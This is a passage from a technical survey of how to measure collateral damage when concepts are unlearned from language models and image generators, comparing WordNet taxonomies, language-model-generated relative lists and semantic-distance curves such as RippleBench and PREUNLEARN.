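The table below shows which relations each set covers. "By chance" means that such items may appear even though nobody looked for them. For WMDP, a broader school subject counts as a hypernym and a neighbouring one as a co-hyponym. The RippleEdits row is empty because its two preservation tests cover only other facts about the edited subject.

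The hyponym column is nearly empty partly because most of the language-model sets target named individuals, and an individual such as Stephen King has no subtypes. This doesn't explain the gap in the "other senses" column, since many names are also ordinary words, such as "Prince".

| Preservation set | Hypernyms | Hyponyms | Co-hyponyms | Other senses | Unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
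| zsRE | No | No | By chance | No | Yes |
| CounterFact | No | No | By chance | No | By chance |
| RippleEdits | No | No | No | No | No |
| TOFU | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MMLU, as used with WMDP | By chance | No | By chance | No | Yes |
| RWKU, with its general tests | By chance | No | By chance | No | Yes |
| Ten object classes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hand-picked characters and artists | No | No | Yes | No | By chance |
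| COCO captions | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance | Yes |

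## Building a test set from a lexical taxonomy

A tester can use a taxonomy to fill most of those gaps deliberately. For the test to be fair, the tester also has to make the groups of relatives comparable and keep the taxonomy's own oddities from affecting the results. This section again uses the English springer as the target.

### Collecting the relatives

The tester starts from a synset rather than a word, because a word may belong to several synsets. "Horse" has five in WordNet 3.1, as Georgiev and Georgiev point out: the animal, a piece of gymnastics equipment, the knight in chess, a sawhorse and the cavalry. A program that looked up siblings for the word would return both zebras and pawns. Choosing the right sense of an ambiguous name is a problem in itself, but "English springer" has only one sense. Each synset also has an identifying number, such as 102104692-n, which ConceptNet's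 *english springer* entry links to. Publishing this number lets another laboratory start from the same synset.

Following the links up from there gives the hypernyms "springer spaniel", "spaniel", "sporting dog", "hunting dog" and "dog", where the route divides between "canine" and "domestic animal". Following them down gives hyponyms, but the English springer has none. The same is true of 65,031 of the 82,192 noun meanings that Georgiev and Georgiev count, so a test of narrower concepts needs a broader target. "Spaniel" has eleven hyponyms, seven directly below it and four one level further down.

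Siblings are one step up and one step down the taxonomy, and the only one here is the Welsh springer. Cousins are two steps up and two down, such as the American and Irish water spaniels in ConceptNet's *water spaniel* entry. The Clumber is two steps up and one down, so it is neither. One sibling is too few to measure anything reliably. The tester could instead treat every breed under "spaniel" as one group of near neighbours, provided they settle on this rule before seeing any results.

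Cassotti, De Pascale and Tahmasebi (2024), in *Using Synchronic Definitions and Semantic Relations to Classify Semantic Change Types*, used the same method to study how words change their meaning over time. They extracted pairs of synsets with a direct hypernym link, pairs with a shared parent (co-hyponyms), and random unrelated pairs, using at most 30,000 training examples of each kind to prevent any one relation from dominating. They then trained a classifier to identify the relation from the two dictionary definitions alone. It recognised 95% of unrelated pairs and about 90% of hypernym and hyponym pairs, but only 83% of co-hyponyms. Anyone who uses a model to check the labels in a test set should therefore expect the most errors on co-hyponyms.

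### Making the groups comparable

The list will include concepts that the base model never handled well, such as the oboe and the bell cote for Stable Diffusion. A further drop on these concepts is hard to interpret. Testing every candidate on the base model first, and discarding those below some threshold, say eight recognisable pictures out of ten, avoids this problem. Cohen and colleagues filtered the RippleEdits questions in the same way.

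This filter can make an edit look more harmful than it is. Suppose a model draws a field spaniel correctly 70% of the time, but by luck gets nine out of ten right in the filtering round. It would probably score closer to seven in a second round, even without an edit. Testers can avoid this by generating new pictures from the base model and comparing the edited model's pictures with those.

The groups also differ in ways unrelated to the taxonomy. "Dog" is a much more common term than "Clumber spaniel", and a model has presumably seen it far more often. If an edit harms "Clumber spaniel" more than "dog", the reason might be that the term is rarer.

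Word counts help here. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, took theirs from Google Ngrams, which at the time covered 4.5 million English books published between 1800 and 2008. WordNet has counts for individual senses, but they covered fewer than 10% of the concepts in the study and proved unreliable in early trials. Google Ngrams counts a word in all its senses together, so the count for "pointer" includes many uses, in fact most of them, that have nothing to do with the breed of dog.

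Hypernyms and siblings cannot be matched exactly, because no dog breed appears in print as often as "animal". It is more practical to give each related item its own unrelated control, with a similar word frequency and base-model score. In an invented example, the base model scores 85% on both the Sussex spaniel and the bassoon, and the edited model scores 60% on the spaniel and 82% on the bassoon. The edit lowered the score on the bassoon, an unrelated concept of about the same difficulty, by 3 points, so being a spaniel might explain the other 22 points of the spaniel's 25-point fall.

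Controls should come from distant branches, and a random draw is the easiest way to get them. Cassotti and colleagues drew random pairs from the same part of speech and excluded any that were related. Like COCO captions and general exams, random controls can also reveal unexpected damage.

Finally, each item needs several prompts. An image generator may still draw a good Clumber for "a photo of a Clumber spaniel" but fail when the dog is swimming. For language models, the form of the question may matter as well as its subject. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee introduced a preservation set of questions with sentence structures similar to those in the material being removed. If the sibling questions in a test copied the wording of the forget set while the controls did not, damage to the model's handling of that wording would look like damage to the siblings.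 Using the same templates for every group prevents this.

### Measuring distance in the tree

Sorting by relation puts the Irish water spaniel and the English setter in different groups, but doesn't measure how far either is from the target. Three common formulas convert the positions of two concepts in the tree into a similarity score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the concepts are the same or too close for the formula to distinguish.

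*Path similarity* counts the links on the shortest route from one synset up to a shared hypernym and down to the other:

path(a, b) = 1 / (1 + number of links)

A parent and child score 0.5, and two siblings score 0.33, wherever they are in the tree.

*Wu–Palmer similarity* also takes depth into account, on the reasoning that two concepts with a very specific category in common are more alike than two that share only a vague one:

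WP(a, b) = 2 × depth(lowest shared hypernym) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

Depth here is the number of synsets from the top of the noun taxonomy down to the concept, counting both ends. WordNet's longer route to "dog" runs

entity → physical entity → object → whole → living thing → organism → animal → chordate → vertebrate → mammal → placental → carnivore → canine → dog

which puts "dog" at depth 14. "Hunting dog" is then at 15, "sporting dog" at 16 and "spaniel" at 17. The Clumber and the springer spaniel are at 18, and the English springer is at 19.

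The lowest hypernym that the English springer shares with the Clumber is "spaniel". Their Wu–Palmer similarity is therefore 2 × 17 / (19 + 18), or 0.92. The route between them has three links, so their path similarity is 1/4. The same arithmetic gives these values for the English springer and some of its relatives:

| Compared with | Lowest shared hypernym | Links | Path | Wu–Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
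| Springer spaniel | springer spaniel | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Welsh springer | springer spaniel | 2 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Spaniel | spaniel | 2 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Clumber | spaniel | 3 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Irish water spaniel | spaniel | 4 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| English setter | sporting dog | 5 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dog | dog | 5 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Border collie | dog | 8 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Cat | carnivore | 9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

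The two measures rank these concepts in nearly the same order but space them very differently. Path similarity falls by half between the springer spaniel and the Clumber, while Wu–Palmer similarity hardly changes. The shape of a curve plotting damage against similarity therefore depends on the measure, and means little unless the measure is stated. Rank order is safer to interpret because the two measures nearly agree on it.

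*Lin similarity* replaces depth with information content (IC), a measure of how specific a concept is:

Lin(a, b) = 2 × IC(lowest shared hypernym) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

In its original form, IC depends on how rarely a concept and its hyponyms occur in a large body of text. Later versions need only the taxonomy. One of the seven that Georgiev and Georgiev list is

IC(c) = 1 − log n / log 82,192

where n is the number of synsets at or below c. A concept with nothing below it has an IC of 1, and "entity", at the top, has an IC of 0. There are twelve synsets at or below "spaniel", which gives it an IC of 0.78. Both breeds have an IC of 1, so the Lin similarity of the English springer and the Clumber is also 0.78. For the English and Welsh springers, whose parent covers only three synsets, it is 0.90.

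Georgiev and Georgiev compared 46 such measures with human ratings of 65 pairs of nouns. Measures that use IC had an average correlation of 0.84 with the ratings, nearly the same as the 0.82 for those based on paths and depths. Measures based on the overlap between two words' sets of hypernyms did worse, at 0.67. Many of the formulas' inventors had used the same 65 pairs while developing them, so agreement may be lower on other words. A measure that correlates well with ratings of everyday nouns also may not sensibly rank closely related concepts, such as breeds of spaniel.

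### WordNet's weaknesses as a ruler

Some links in WordNet span a larger difference in meaning than others. "Thing" is directly below "entity", just as "English springer" is directly below "springer spaniel", so path similarity is 0.5 for both pairs. Some branches are also more finely divided than others. In the three that Hollink and colleagues studied, edible fruit has at most five levels, hand tools six and musical instruments seven. Two links among fruits may therefore span a larger difference in meaning than two links among instruments.

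"Dog" also has a second hypernym, "domestic animal", which gives a shorter route that puts "dog" at depth 9 instead of 14. With that route, the Wu–Palmer similarity of the English springer and the Clumber falls from 0.92 to 0.89, and that of the English springer and the Border collie falls from 0.78 to 0.69. The dogs stay in the same order of similarity, but researchers cannot combine figures from studies that used different routes. Georgiev and Georgiev's version of the formula lowers the values again, because it gives the top of the tree a depth of 0 instead of 1.

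Path lengths have a similar problem. A program that ignores the direction of the links may find a shortcut that never passes through the lowest shared hypernym. In Georgiev and Georgiev's example, "workspace" and "yellow" are 12 links apart by the shortest route and 14 through their shared hypernym.

Some of WordNet's senses are too close in meaning to test separately. For example, it has one synset for a book as a published work and another for a book as a bound object with pages. An edit could hardly remove the first without affecting the second, so it would be unreasonable to treat the second as a neighbour to preserve.

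Other categories reflect just one of several possible ways to sort things. WordNet puts the Blenheim spaniel under "toy dog" rather than "spaniel". A list confined to the spaniel branch would therefore have missed it, even though it was one of the breeds that Bui and colleagues found to be damaged.

Many names are missing from WordNet. Princeton University last updated its nouns in 2011, and it has no entry for Pikachu. Names and brands are a large share of what developers want to remove from image generators. Even when a name is present, its siblings may be of little use. WordNet lists Vincent van Gogh among many painters from different centuries and with very different styles, so a tester who wants to know whether an edit has harmed other Post-Impressionists has to find them elsewhere.

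### The level people use

Five synsets separate "animal" from "canine": chordate, vertebrate, mammal, placental and carnivore. Few people would ask an image generator for a chordate, and it isn't clear what a correct picture would show. If a test included every hypernym, many of its prompts would use words like this.

In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and colleagues proposed that one level in a hierarchy of concepts, the *basic level*, matters more to people than the others. Hollink and colleagues summarise three of the Rosch group's findings, which can be used to identify that level. People answer "Is this a chair?" faster than "Is this furniture?" When they name a picture, they say "apple", not "golden delicious". And they list many more properties for "car" than for "vehicle", but only a few more for "sports car" than for "car". Similarly, most people who see an English springer say "dog", not "canine"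 or the name of the breed. Expertise changes this, so a breeder may name the breed just as quickly.

People write the captions and most of the text that models learn from, so "dog" probably appears in training data far more often than "canine" or "Clumber spaniel". If an edit leaves "dog" intact but harms "canine", the cause could be the word's rarity rather than its place in the hierarchy. For most targets, the nearest basic-level hypernym and one broad category, such as "animal", are more informative than the full chain.

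The basic level also affects which concepts count as siblings. In WordNet, "dog" is directly below "canine", alongside "wolf" and "fox", while "cat" is a cousin, two steps up and two down. Most people would probably name the cat as the dog's sibling before the wolf or fox. A tester who removes the technical levels gets the shorter tree used earlier, in which cats and dogs are siblings under "animal". Either choice is reasonable, but the wolf is a much harder test for an image generator than the cat because wolves look so much like some dogs.

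WordNet doesn't mark the basic level, so two researchers in Hollink's team labelled 518 synsets by hand and judged 161 to be basic. They agreed on 453 of the 518. They disagreed about "berry", for example, which one labelled as basic while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry".

Hollink and colleagues then trained a program to predict the labels from features such as a synset's depth, the frequency of its words and the length of its definition. Within a single branch, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on basic and on other concepts) was 95% for fruit and 84% for musical instruments. On a branch it hadn't seen in training, its agreement with the human labels fell to between 0.27 and 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dividing the structural features by their average for the branch raised agreement to 0.74 for tools and 0.62 for fruit, but only to 0.37 for instruments.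 That isn't reliable enough to label all of WordNet automatically, but two people can label a test of a few dozen items by hand in an afternoon.

### BLESS and relations beyond the taxonomy

Testing a model relation by relation is older than concept edits. *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation* (Baroni and Lenci, 2011) presents BLESS, a dataset for testing models that represent each word as a vector based on the words that occur near it. It contains 200 everyday nouns, half for living things and half for objects, each paired with words in several named relations. "Alligator", for example, has "lizard" as a co-hyponym, "animal" as a hypernym, "mouth" as a part, "aquatic" as an attribute and "swim" as a typical event. The dataset also includes random words, such as "message", as controls.

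For each noun, the tester finds which word in each relation is closest to it in the model, then compares the relations across all 200 nouns. This shows whether siblings, parts or words in some other relation tend to be nearest, which a single average would hide. The same comparison would also work for an edited model, using the drop in accuracy instead of closeness.

BLESS wouldn't be enough by itself, because it has no hyponyms and no other senses of a word. But its attributes and events are a useful addition to a taxonomy of nouns, which has no link from "alligator" to "swim". An edit that removed alligators might well affect pictures of things swimming.

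### Asking a language model for the relatives

A language model can supply associations of this kind, including for names that WordNet lacks. Mahan, Yeats and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a tool called autoeval-unlearning to collect them. Their paper, *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*, appears in *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), the Computer Vision Foundation's list of papers from a CVPR workshop. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues described the group's earlier tool, autoeval-dmun, in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025). That tool ranked nearby concepts by closeness without sorting them by relation.

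Given a target, the new tool asks a language model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, for up to ten items in each of these groups:

| Relation | What the tool asks for | Example for "Harry Potter" |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | broader categories | children's literature |
| Sibling | similar but separate things | Percy Jackson |
| Instance | specific examples of the target | Severus Snape |
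| Attribute | parts or properties | Quidditch, broomsticks |
| Coincidental associate | things that turn up in the same situations | owls |

It includes the hypernyms as hints when it asks for siblings, which is roughly equivalent to walking up the tree and back down. It also asks the language model a series of yes-or-no questions to find which attributes are unique to the target. One question is whether the attribute exists only because of the target. For Harry Potter, this is true of Quidditch but not of broomsticks, so an edit that removes Harry Potter should also remove Quidditch but leave broomsticks intact.

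For their experiments on language models, Mahan and colleagues generated about ten question-answer pairs for each item, 50 for the target and 100 on general knowledge. They scored the models' answers with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between a model's answer and the expected one, and averaged the results over eight targets. They tried gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO (Negative Preference Optimisation), a gentler variant of gradient ascent.

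Under gradient ascent, scores for every relation fell until they were close to zero at about the fifteenth pass through the training data. The other two methods also trained the model on a retain set of general-knowledge questions. With these methods, scores on general knowledge rose while scores for the target's relatives fell, so a tester who checked only general knowledge would have concluded that the edit had improved the model.

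The group then added questions about siblings to the retain set. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the other relations changed very little and the sibling scores rose slightly, but the target was harder to remove. Protecting the siblings seems to have protected everything around them, including some of the target.

That is good for hypernyms and for shared attributes such as broomsticks. But Severus Snape and Quidditch are part of Harry Potter, so if a model can still answer questions about them as well as before, that is under-erasure. An average over all the groups would mix the good results with the under-erasure. The rise in sibling scores may partly reflect wording, as with zsRE, because ROUGE gives higher scores to answers in the expected style.

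Mahan and colleagues applied this distinction to image generators by modifying two erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, ESD and Receler. They added siblings to the retain set and unique attributes to the forget set, so removing Star Wars would mean protecting Star Trek and removing lightsabers. They generated separate lists for training and testing, so the test is less likely to just repeat the training items. Some overlap is still probable, because a language model asked twice for characters similar to Mickey Mouse will tend to name Donald Duck both times.

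The evaluation compared 30 pictures of each concept from the base model with 30 from the edited one, using KID (Kernel Inception Distance), a statistic similar to FID. KID measures how much the pictures have changed, not whether they have got worse. If an edited model draws Goofy in a different pose and against a different background, KID may rise even though every picture is still clearly Goofy. Adding a recognition test would help separate harmless changes from collateral damage.

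The tool's published lists also contain mistakes that a taxonomy would mostly avoid. Gryffindor, one of the houses at Harry Potter's school, is listed as a unique attribute, an instance and a coincidental associate. Chewbacca is listed as both an attribute and an instance of Star Wars. Three of Mickey Mouse's ten coincidental associates, Minnie Mouse, Pluto and Goofy, are also on his list of siblings. An item in two groups pulls their averages together and makes the relations look more alike than they are. In Mickey's case, the overlap could also make training on siblings appear to protect his associates, only because the two lists share characters.

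Other entries are near-duplicates. The tool has a step for removing repeats, but "Magical realism" and "Magic realism" both appear as hypernyms of Harry Potter, and neither describes the books well. Mickey Mouse is both a "beloved mascot" and an "adored mascot". His list of unique attributes is empty, and *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 film that made him famous, is classified as a coincidental associate.

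Mahan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's quality depends on its language model, and that specialised subjects such as medical terms might cause problems. The tool also deliberately avoids fixed lists, which makes it hard to use with existing benchmarks. WordNet gives every laboratory the same relatives for the same synset, but a language model may give different ones each time. A tester can avoid this variation by generating the lists once, assigning each item to a single relation by hand, and publishing the result for others to reuse. For an ordinary noun such as "spaniel", WordNet is the better place to start, with a language model to suggest the associations it lacks. For Pikachu, most of the related terms have to come from the language model, and checking them by hand matters much more.

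## Measuring damage against model-based semantic distance

WordNet and autoeval-unlearning both sort a target's relatives into groups. Some researchers instead measure every test concept's distance from the target on a single scale and plot damage against it. They usually compute the distance with a model, which can compare any two names or passages, including names that no taxonomy lists.

### The damage curve

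Rinberg and colleagues call the drop in performance on a concept, Δ(c), the *knowledge-delta*. Their *semantic distance* is any number, zero or more, that expresses how far apart two concepts are. It doesn't have to be symmetric, so Clumber spaniels could be nearer to gundogs than gundogs are to Clumber spaniels. The *ripple-effect function* combines the two by averaging the drop over all test concepts at the same distance:

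R(x) = (1/n) × Σ Δ(c′)

Here the sum runs over the n test concepts c′ at distance x from the target. Plotting R(x) for every x gives the damage curve. In an invented example, an edit removes the English springer from a language model, and testers ask the model about two concepts at each of three distances:

| Distance | Concept | Base score | Edited score | Drop | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
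| 1 | Welsh springer | 80% | 50% | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | Clumber spaniel | 70% | 50% | 20 | |
| 2 | Border collie | 80% | 62% | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | Cat | 90% | 88% | 2 | |
| 3 | Bassoon | 85% | 84% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | School bus | 90% | 89% | 1 | |

The curve falls from 25 to 10 to 1. The middle value does not match the damage for either the collie or the cat, so a damage curve is easier to interpret if testers also plot the spread at each distance.

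### RippleBench's biology test

Rinberg and colleagues built their main test from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to label the topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct topics such as *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. They used an *encoder*, a much smaller model, to turn every English Wikipedia article into a vector, and a search program to list the 1,000 articles closest to each topic. Claude then wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article, which produced 352,961 different questions on roughly 70,000 articles.

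An article's place in the list, its *retrieval rank*, is one measure of distance. For influenza B virus, the first ten places include H3N2, a type of influenza A. Rhinovirus, which causes colds, comes between 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Articles beyond 500 are unrelated, such as one on the database program Berkeley DB.

Rinberg and colleagues warn that rank depends on how densely Wikipedia covers a subject. An article 400 places from influenza may still be closely related to it, but articles only 50 places from the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be becoming less relevant to them. Their main graphs therefore now use the cosine similarity of the two articles' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and lower when they diverge. The order of the eight methods is the same on either scale.

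Crowd workers judged which of two topics was closer to a third. They chose the higher-ranked topic 85% to 97% of the time when it was in the top ten and the other was far down the list, but no more often than chance when both were far down. The ranks are therefore good enough to sort topics into broad bands, but a difference between places 300 and 400 means little.

The test covered eight edited versions of Llama 3 8B, each made with a different unlearning method. The base model scored about equally well at every distance. All eight edited models lost accuracy near the target, and nearly all recovered further away, but their curves had different shapes:

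- ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, recovered smoothly with distance.
- Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later retraining, fell steeply and stayed low at every distance.
- RR, which redirects the activations for unwanted topics, and PB&J, which removes directions from them, were close to the base model on distant topics.

The other three were RMU, a variant of RMU, and RepNoise. An earlier study of the same edited models had reported minimal losses on MMLU, so the curves showed damage that a general exam largely did not detect.

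The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the method than on the base model. ELM gave nearly identical curves on Llama 3, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi, although Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. RMU's curve on Zephyr closely matched its curve on Llama 3. Over eight saved stages of unlearning, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, while with ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. The ranking of two methods could therefore depend on when training stops.

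### The gap beside the target

Rinberg and colleagues also found what they call a "bomb-next-door" gap, in which the edited models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics. In an earlier version of the work, with 49,247 questions, they found a similar gap on new questions about the very topics that WMDP covers. Semantic distance can't explain a gap between questions on the same topics, so the bomb-next-door gap may not be evidence of precise removal.

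They attribute the gap to the methods suppressing particular wordings more than the knowledge behind them. That would be under-erasure, since anyone who rephrased a question could still get the answer. The new questions may also be easier than WMDP's, in which case part of the gap would exist before any edit. Comparing the base model's scores on the two sets would show how much.

The earlier version of the work concluded that damage depended more on whether a topic came from WMDP than on any gradual measure of distance. The later version, which has seven times as many questions, reports that damage declines with distance.

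The later version counts each question at nearly eight distances on average, because many articles are on the lists of several WMDP topics. This probably makes the decline look gentler than it is. Rhinovirus, for example, might be 60 places from one topic and 700 from another. Each method removed all the topics together, so any damage to rhinovirus probably comes mostly from the nearer topic, but the curve also counts that damage at 700. Rinberg and colleagues mention that each article could be counted only at its smallest distance, but they chose to average for simplicity.

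The answer key could also distort the curve. The correct answer is B or C for 82% of the questions, and C alone for 44%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance shouldn't affect the difference between the two models, because both answer the same questions. This is true only if the edit leaves the model's preference for particular letters unchanged. Two equally damaged models would score 44% and 10% if one always answered C and the other always answered A. Shuffling the answer options would remove the problem.

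### Ranking the neighbours of a racing car

For image generators, Yeats and colleagues used a language model's ranking of concepts as the distance. Their tool, autoeval-dmun, prompts a language model three times for ten concepts near the target and merges the answers. It then shuffles the list and has the model sort it by relevance to the target, again three times, and keeps the ten concepts with the best average rank.

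In their main example, they removed "Formula 1 car" from Stable Diffusion with two erasure methods, ESD and Receler. They measured the change in each neighbour with KID, using 30 pictures from the base model and 30 from the edited one. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the neighbours' distance ranks and their KID scores. Rank 1 is the concept nearest the target, so a negative correlation means nearer concepts changed more.

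| Language model that ranked the neighbours | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.126 | −0.356 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.570 | −0.637 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | −0.672 | −0.636 |

All six correlations have the expected sign. With only ten items, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only one (−0.672) does. A one-sided test, which looks only for a correlation in the predicted direction, would lower the threshold to about 0.56 and make four of the six significant.

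Yeats and colleagues conclude that more capable language models predict the damage better. The evidence is weak, because with only ten items even the difference between −0.126 and −0.672 could easily arise by chance. Each model also ranked its own list. The smallest model's list includes both "Indycar" and "Indy car" and ends with a racing motorcycle. The largest model's list has individual racing cars, such as the Chaparral 2J, which Stable Diffusion may never have drawn well. For a fair comparison, all three models would have to rank the same ten concepts.

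The correlations were stronger for "Van Gogh style", which was removed with Receler. They were −0.664, −0.753 and −0.717, all beyond the two-sided threshold. But in two of the three lists, the nearest neighbour is *The Starry Night*, one of Van Gogh's own paintings. An edit that removes his style should change pictures of that painting, so its high rank and large change would indicate successful removal. KID only measures change, so this contributes to the correlation in the same way as damage to Edvard Munch's style.

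The ranking also failed to predict how strongly one edit affected Winnie-the-Pooh. When Yeats and colleagues removed Mickey Mouse with ESD, Pooh was among the characters most affected, along with Donald Duck and Goofy, but the smallest language model had ranked him eighth of ten, behind Bugs Bunny.

### Three layers of Wikipedia text

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, divided distance into three layers instead of using a continuous scale. They converted Wikipedia passages into vectors with MiniLM, a small encoder, and clustered them into ten topics. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages each, for 100 sets in all. They removed each set separately from two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three unlearning methods.

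Layer 1 is the forget set, layer 2 is other passages on the same topic, and layer 3 is passages on the other nine topics. Su and colleagues measured damage by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. They divided the perplexity after the edit by the perplexity before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. For Llama edited with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and compared the model's accuracy on them before and after the edits.

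| Layer | Perplexity ratio | Drop in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1: forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 points |
| 2: same topic | 3.80 | 3.6 points |
| 3: other topics | 2.42 | 2.9 points |

The layers rank in the same order on both measures, but the curves have different shapes. Perplexity falls by about the same amount at each step, while accuracy recovers mostly between the forget set and the rest of its topic and then stays nearly flat. A tester who had only the perplexity ratios would infer a much larger effect of staying on the same topic than one who had only the question accuracy.

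The average ratios had the same order for every combination of model and method, though their size varied widely. Gradient ascent, which has no retain set to constrain it, raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised it by 5% to 65% across the two models.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before running any edit. They divided the logarithm of a test set's perplexity ratio by the logarithm of the forget set's:

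ρ = log(test set's ratio) / log(forget set's ratio)

A value of 0 means the damage stayed within the forget set, and 1 means the test set was damaged as much as the forget set. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

Their prediction program used 80 features of the two sets of passages, such as their length and variety of words. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average vectors. Damage spread less when they were further apart. They also trained a program on the average vectors alone and tested it on topics it hadn't seen. On Llama, its predictions had a rank correlation with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using all the features raised the correlation to 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO, but barely changed it for UNDIAL.

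The general level of these correlations is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Su and colleagues give 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models, apparently from the same kind of test. The comparison between one feature and all 80 is more reliable, because those figures come from the same experiment. It suggests that distance carries much of the information, but that a curve plotting damage against distance alone leaves out other relevant factors, such as text length.

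### Distances inside the language model

In *GONE*, Dahal and colleagues kept only facts more than three database links from the forgotten answer. Facts that are far apart in a database can still be close together in the model, so the researchers also compared the model's internal representations of the retained and forgotten questions. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, and 1.6% of pairs were above 0.8.

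They then split the retained questions into quarters by their average similarity to the forgotten ones, and measured the probability that the edited model gave to the right answer. From the least similar quarter to the most similar, the average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.61 and the average probability fell from 0.85 to 0.75. Dahal and colleagues conclude that the edit mainly damages facts that are close to the target inside the model.

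The figures support this only weakly because they don't include each quarter's probability before the edit, so the questions in the most similar quarter may have been harder from the start. Dahal and colleagues also report an average of 0.852 for all retained questions after their own unlearning method. If both results come from the same edited model, the two middle quarters must average about 0.90, which is higher than the most or the least similar quarter, and damage would not rise steadily with similarity.

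They also offer a mathematical argument. Let zᵢ be the model's representation of the target question, zⱼ its representation of another question, and Δθ the change in the weights. If the effect of a weight change varies smoothly from one question to the next, at a rate limited by a constant L, then for small changes

‖Δzⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Δzᵢ‖ − L × ‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖ × ‖Δθ‖

The left side of the inequality is how far the other question's representation moves. When the two questions are close enough, the right side is positive, so that representation has to move as well. But the inequality sets a minimum for close neighbours and no maximum for distant ones, which might move just as far. A representation can also move without changing the model's answer.

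Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern for another unlearning method. The closer a retained example was to the forget set in the model's representation space, the more the edited model's answer differed in wording from the original. They used this to improve training by showing the model nearby retained examples more often.

### The circularity objection

Some of these results are partly circular. TIME, the closed-form edit for Stable Diffusion, makes the problem easy to see. Minimising its two squared terms gives

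W′ = W + (Wr − Wc)cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ)

where c encodes the target and r its replacement. For a neighbour whose name the encoder turns into n, the signal that steers the picture changes by

W′n − Wn = (Wr − Wc) × (c·n) / (‖c‖² + λ)

Only c·n, the dot product of the two encoded names, depends on the neighbour. If a tester used it to measure similarity, it would perfectly predict the size of the change at that layer, whatever the words meant. For example, if the encoder gave "dog" and "teapot" similar vectors, removing the concept "dog" would also disturb "teapot". The tester would then report damage to a close neighbour, even though the two words have unrelated meanings.

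*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines "semantic similarity" as the cosine similarity between a model's representations. That is a reasonable measure, but the usual term makes it easy to overlook the assumption that the representations follow meaning. A test of spillover needs to check that assumption, among other things.

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured what share of each target concept's internal activations in Stable Diffusion fell close to those of at least one neighbouring concept before any edit. This overlap was 0.89 for "dog", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". They then removed each target with an aggressive method called STEREO. Their score for preserving the neighbours, out of 100, was 1.8 for "dog" and 32.0 for "castle".

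The overlap predicted the damage well, but it doesn't match ordinary ideas of relatedness. The neighbours of "castle" include "fortress" and "citadel", which are surely at least as close to it in meaning as "donkey" is to "horse". The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", which an edit to remove dogs should remove too. Part of the low score for "dog" therefore reflects successful removal, and the overlap can't distinguish this from damage.

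The studies differ in how far their distances depend on the model being edited:

| Study | Edited model | Source of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rinberg and colleagues | Language models | A separate text encoder |
| Yeats and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Rankings by a language model |
| Su and colleagues | Language models | A separate text encoder |
| Dahal and colleagues | Language model | The model's own representations |
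| Xu and colleagues | Language model | The model's own representations |
| Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | The model's own activations |

Measuring distance with a separate encoder or language model makes the test less circular, because the edit's algebra doesn't force the damage to follow that model's distances. It still can't replace human judgement, since the separate model and the edited one were probably trained on much of the same text. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their retrieval system picks up words and topics that occur together, not logical or causal connections. Two scientists who often appear in the same articles may be close in both models even if their work has little in common. If damage fell with distance, this would therefore show that it follows patterns in the text, and only distances collected from people could show whether it also follows what people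 consider related.

None of this matters when the aim is to protect a model, as it is for Xu and colleagues. They need to know which examples are at risk, and the model's own representations may be the best guide. It matters more when testers want to compare edits across models. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between concepts in the text encoders of two newer image generators, SDXL and FLUX. Nine of the ten concepts tested in SDXL overlapped with others, but none of the five tested in FLUX did. Edits to FLUX still damaged neighbouring concepts more than others, so a tester who chose the preservation set by overlap in FLUX's text encoder would have found no neighbours to test.

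## Using human similarity norms to predict spillover

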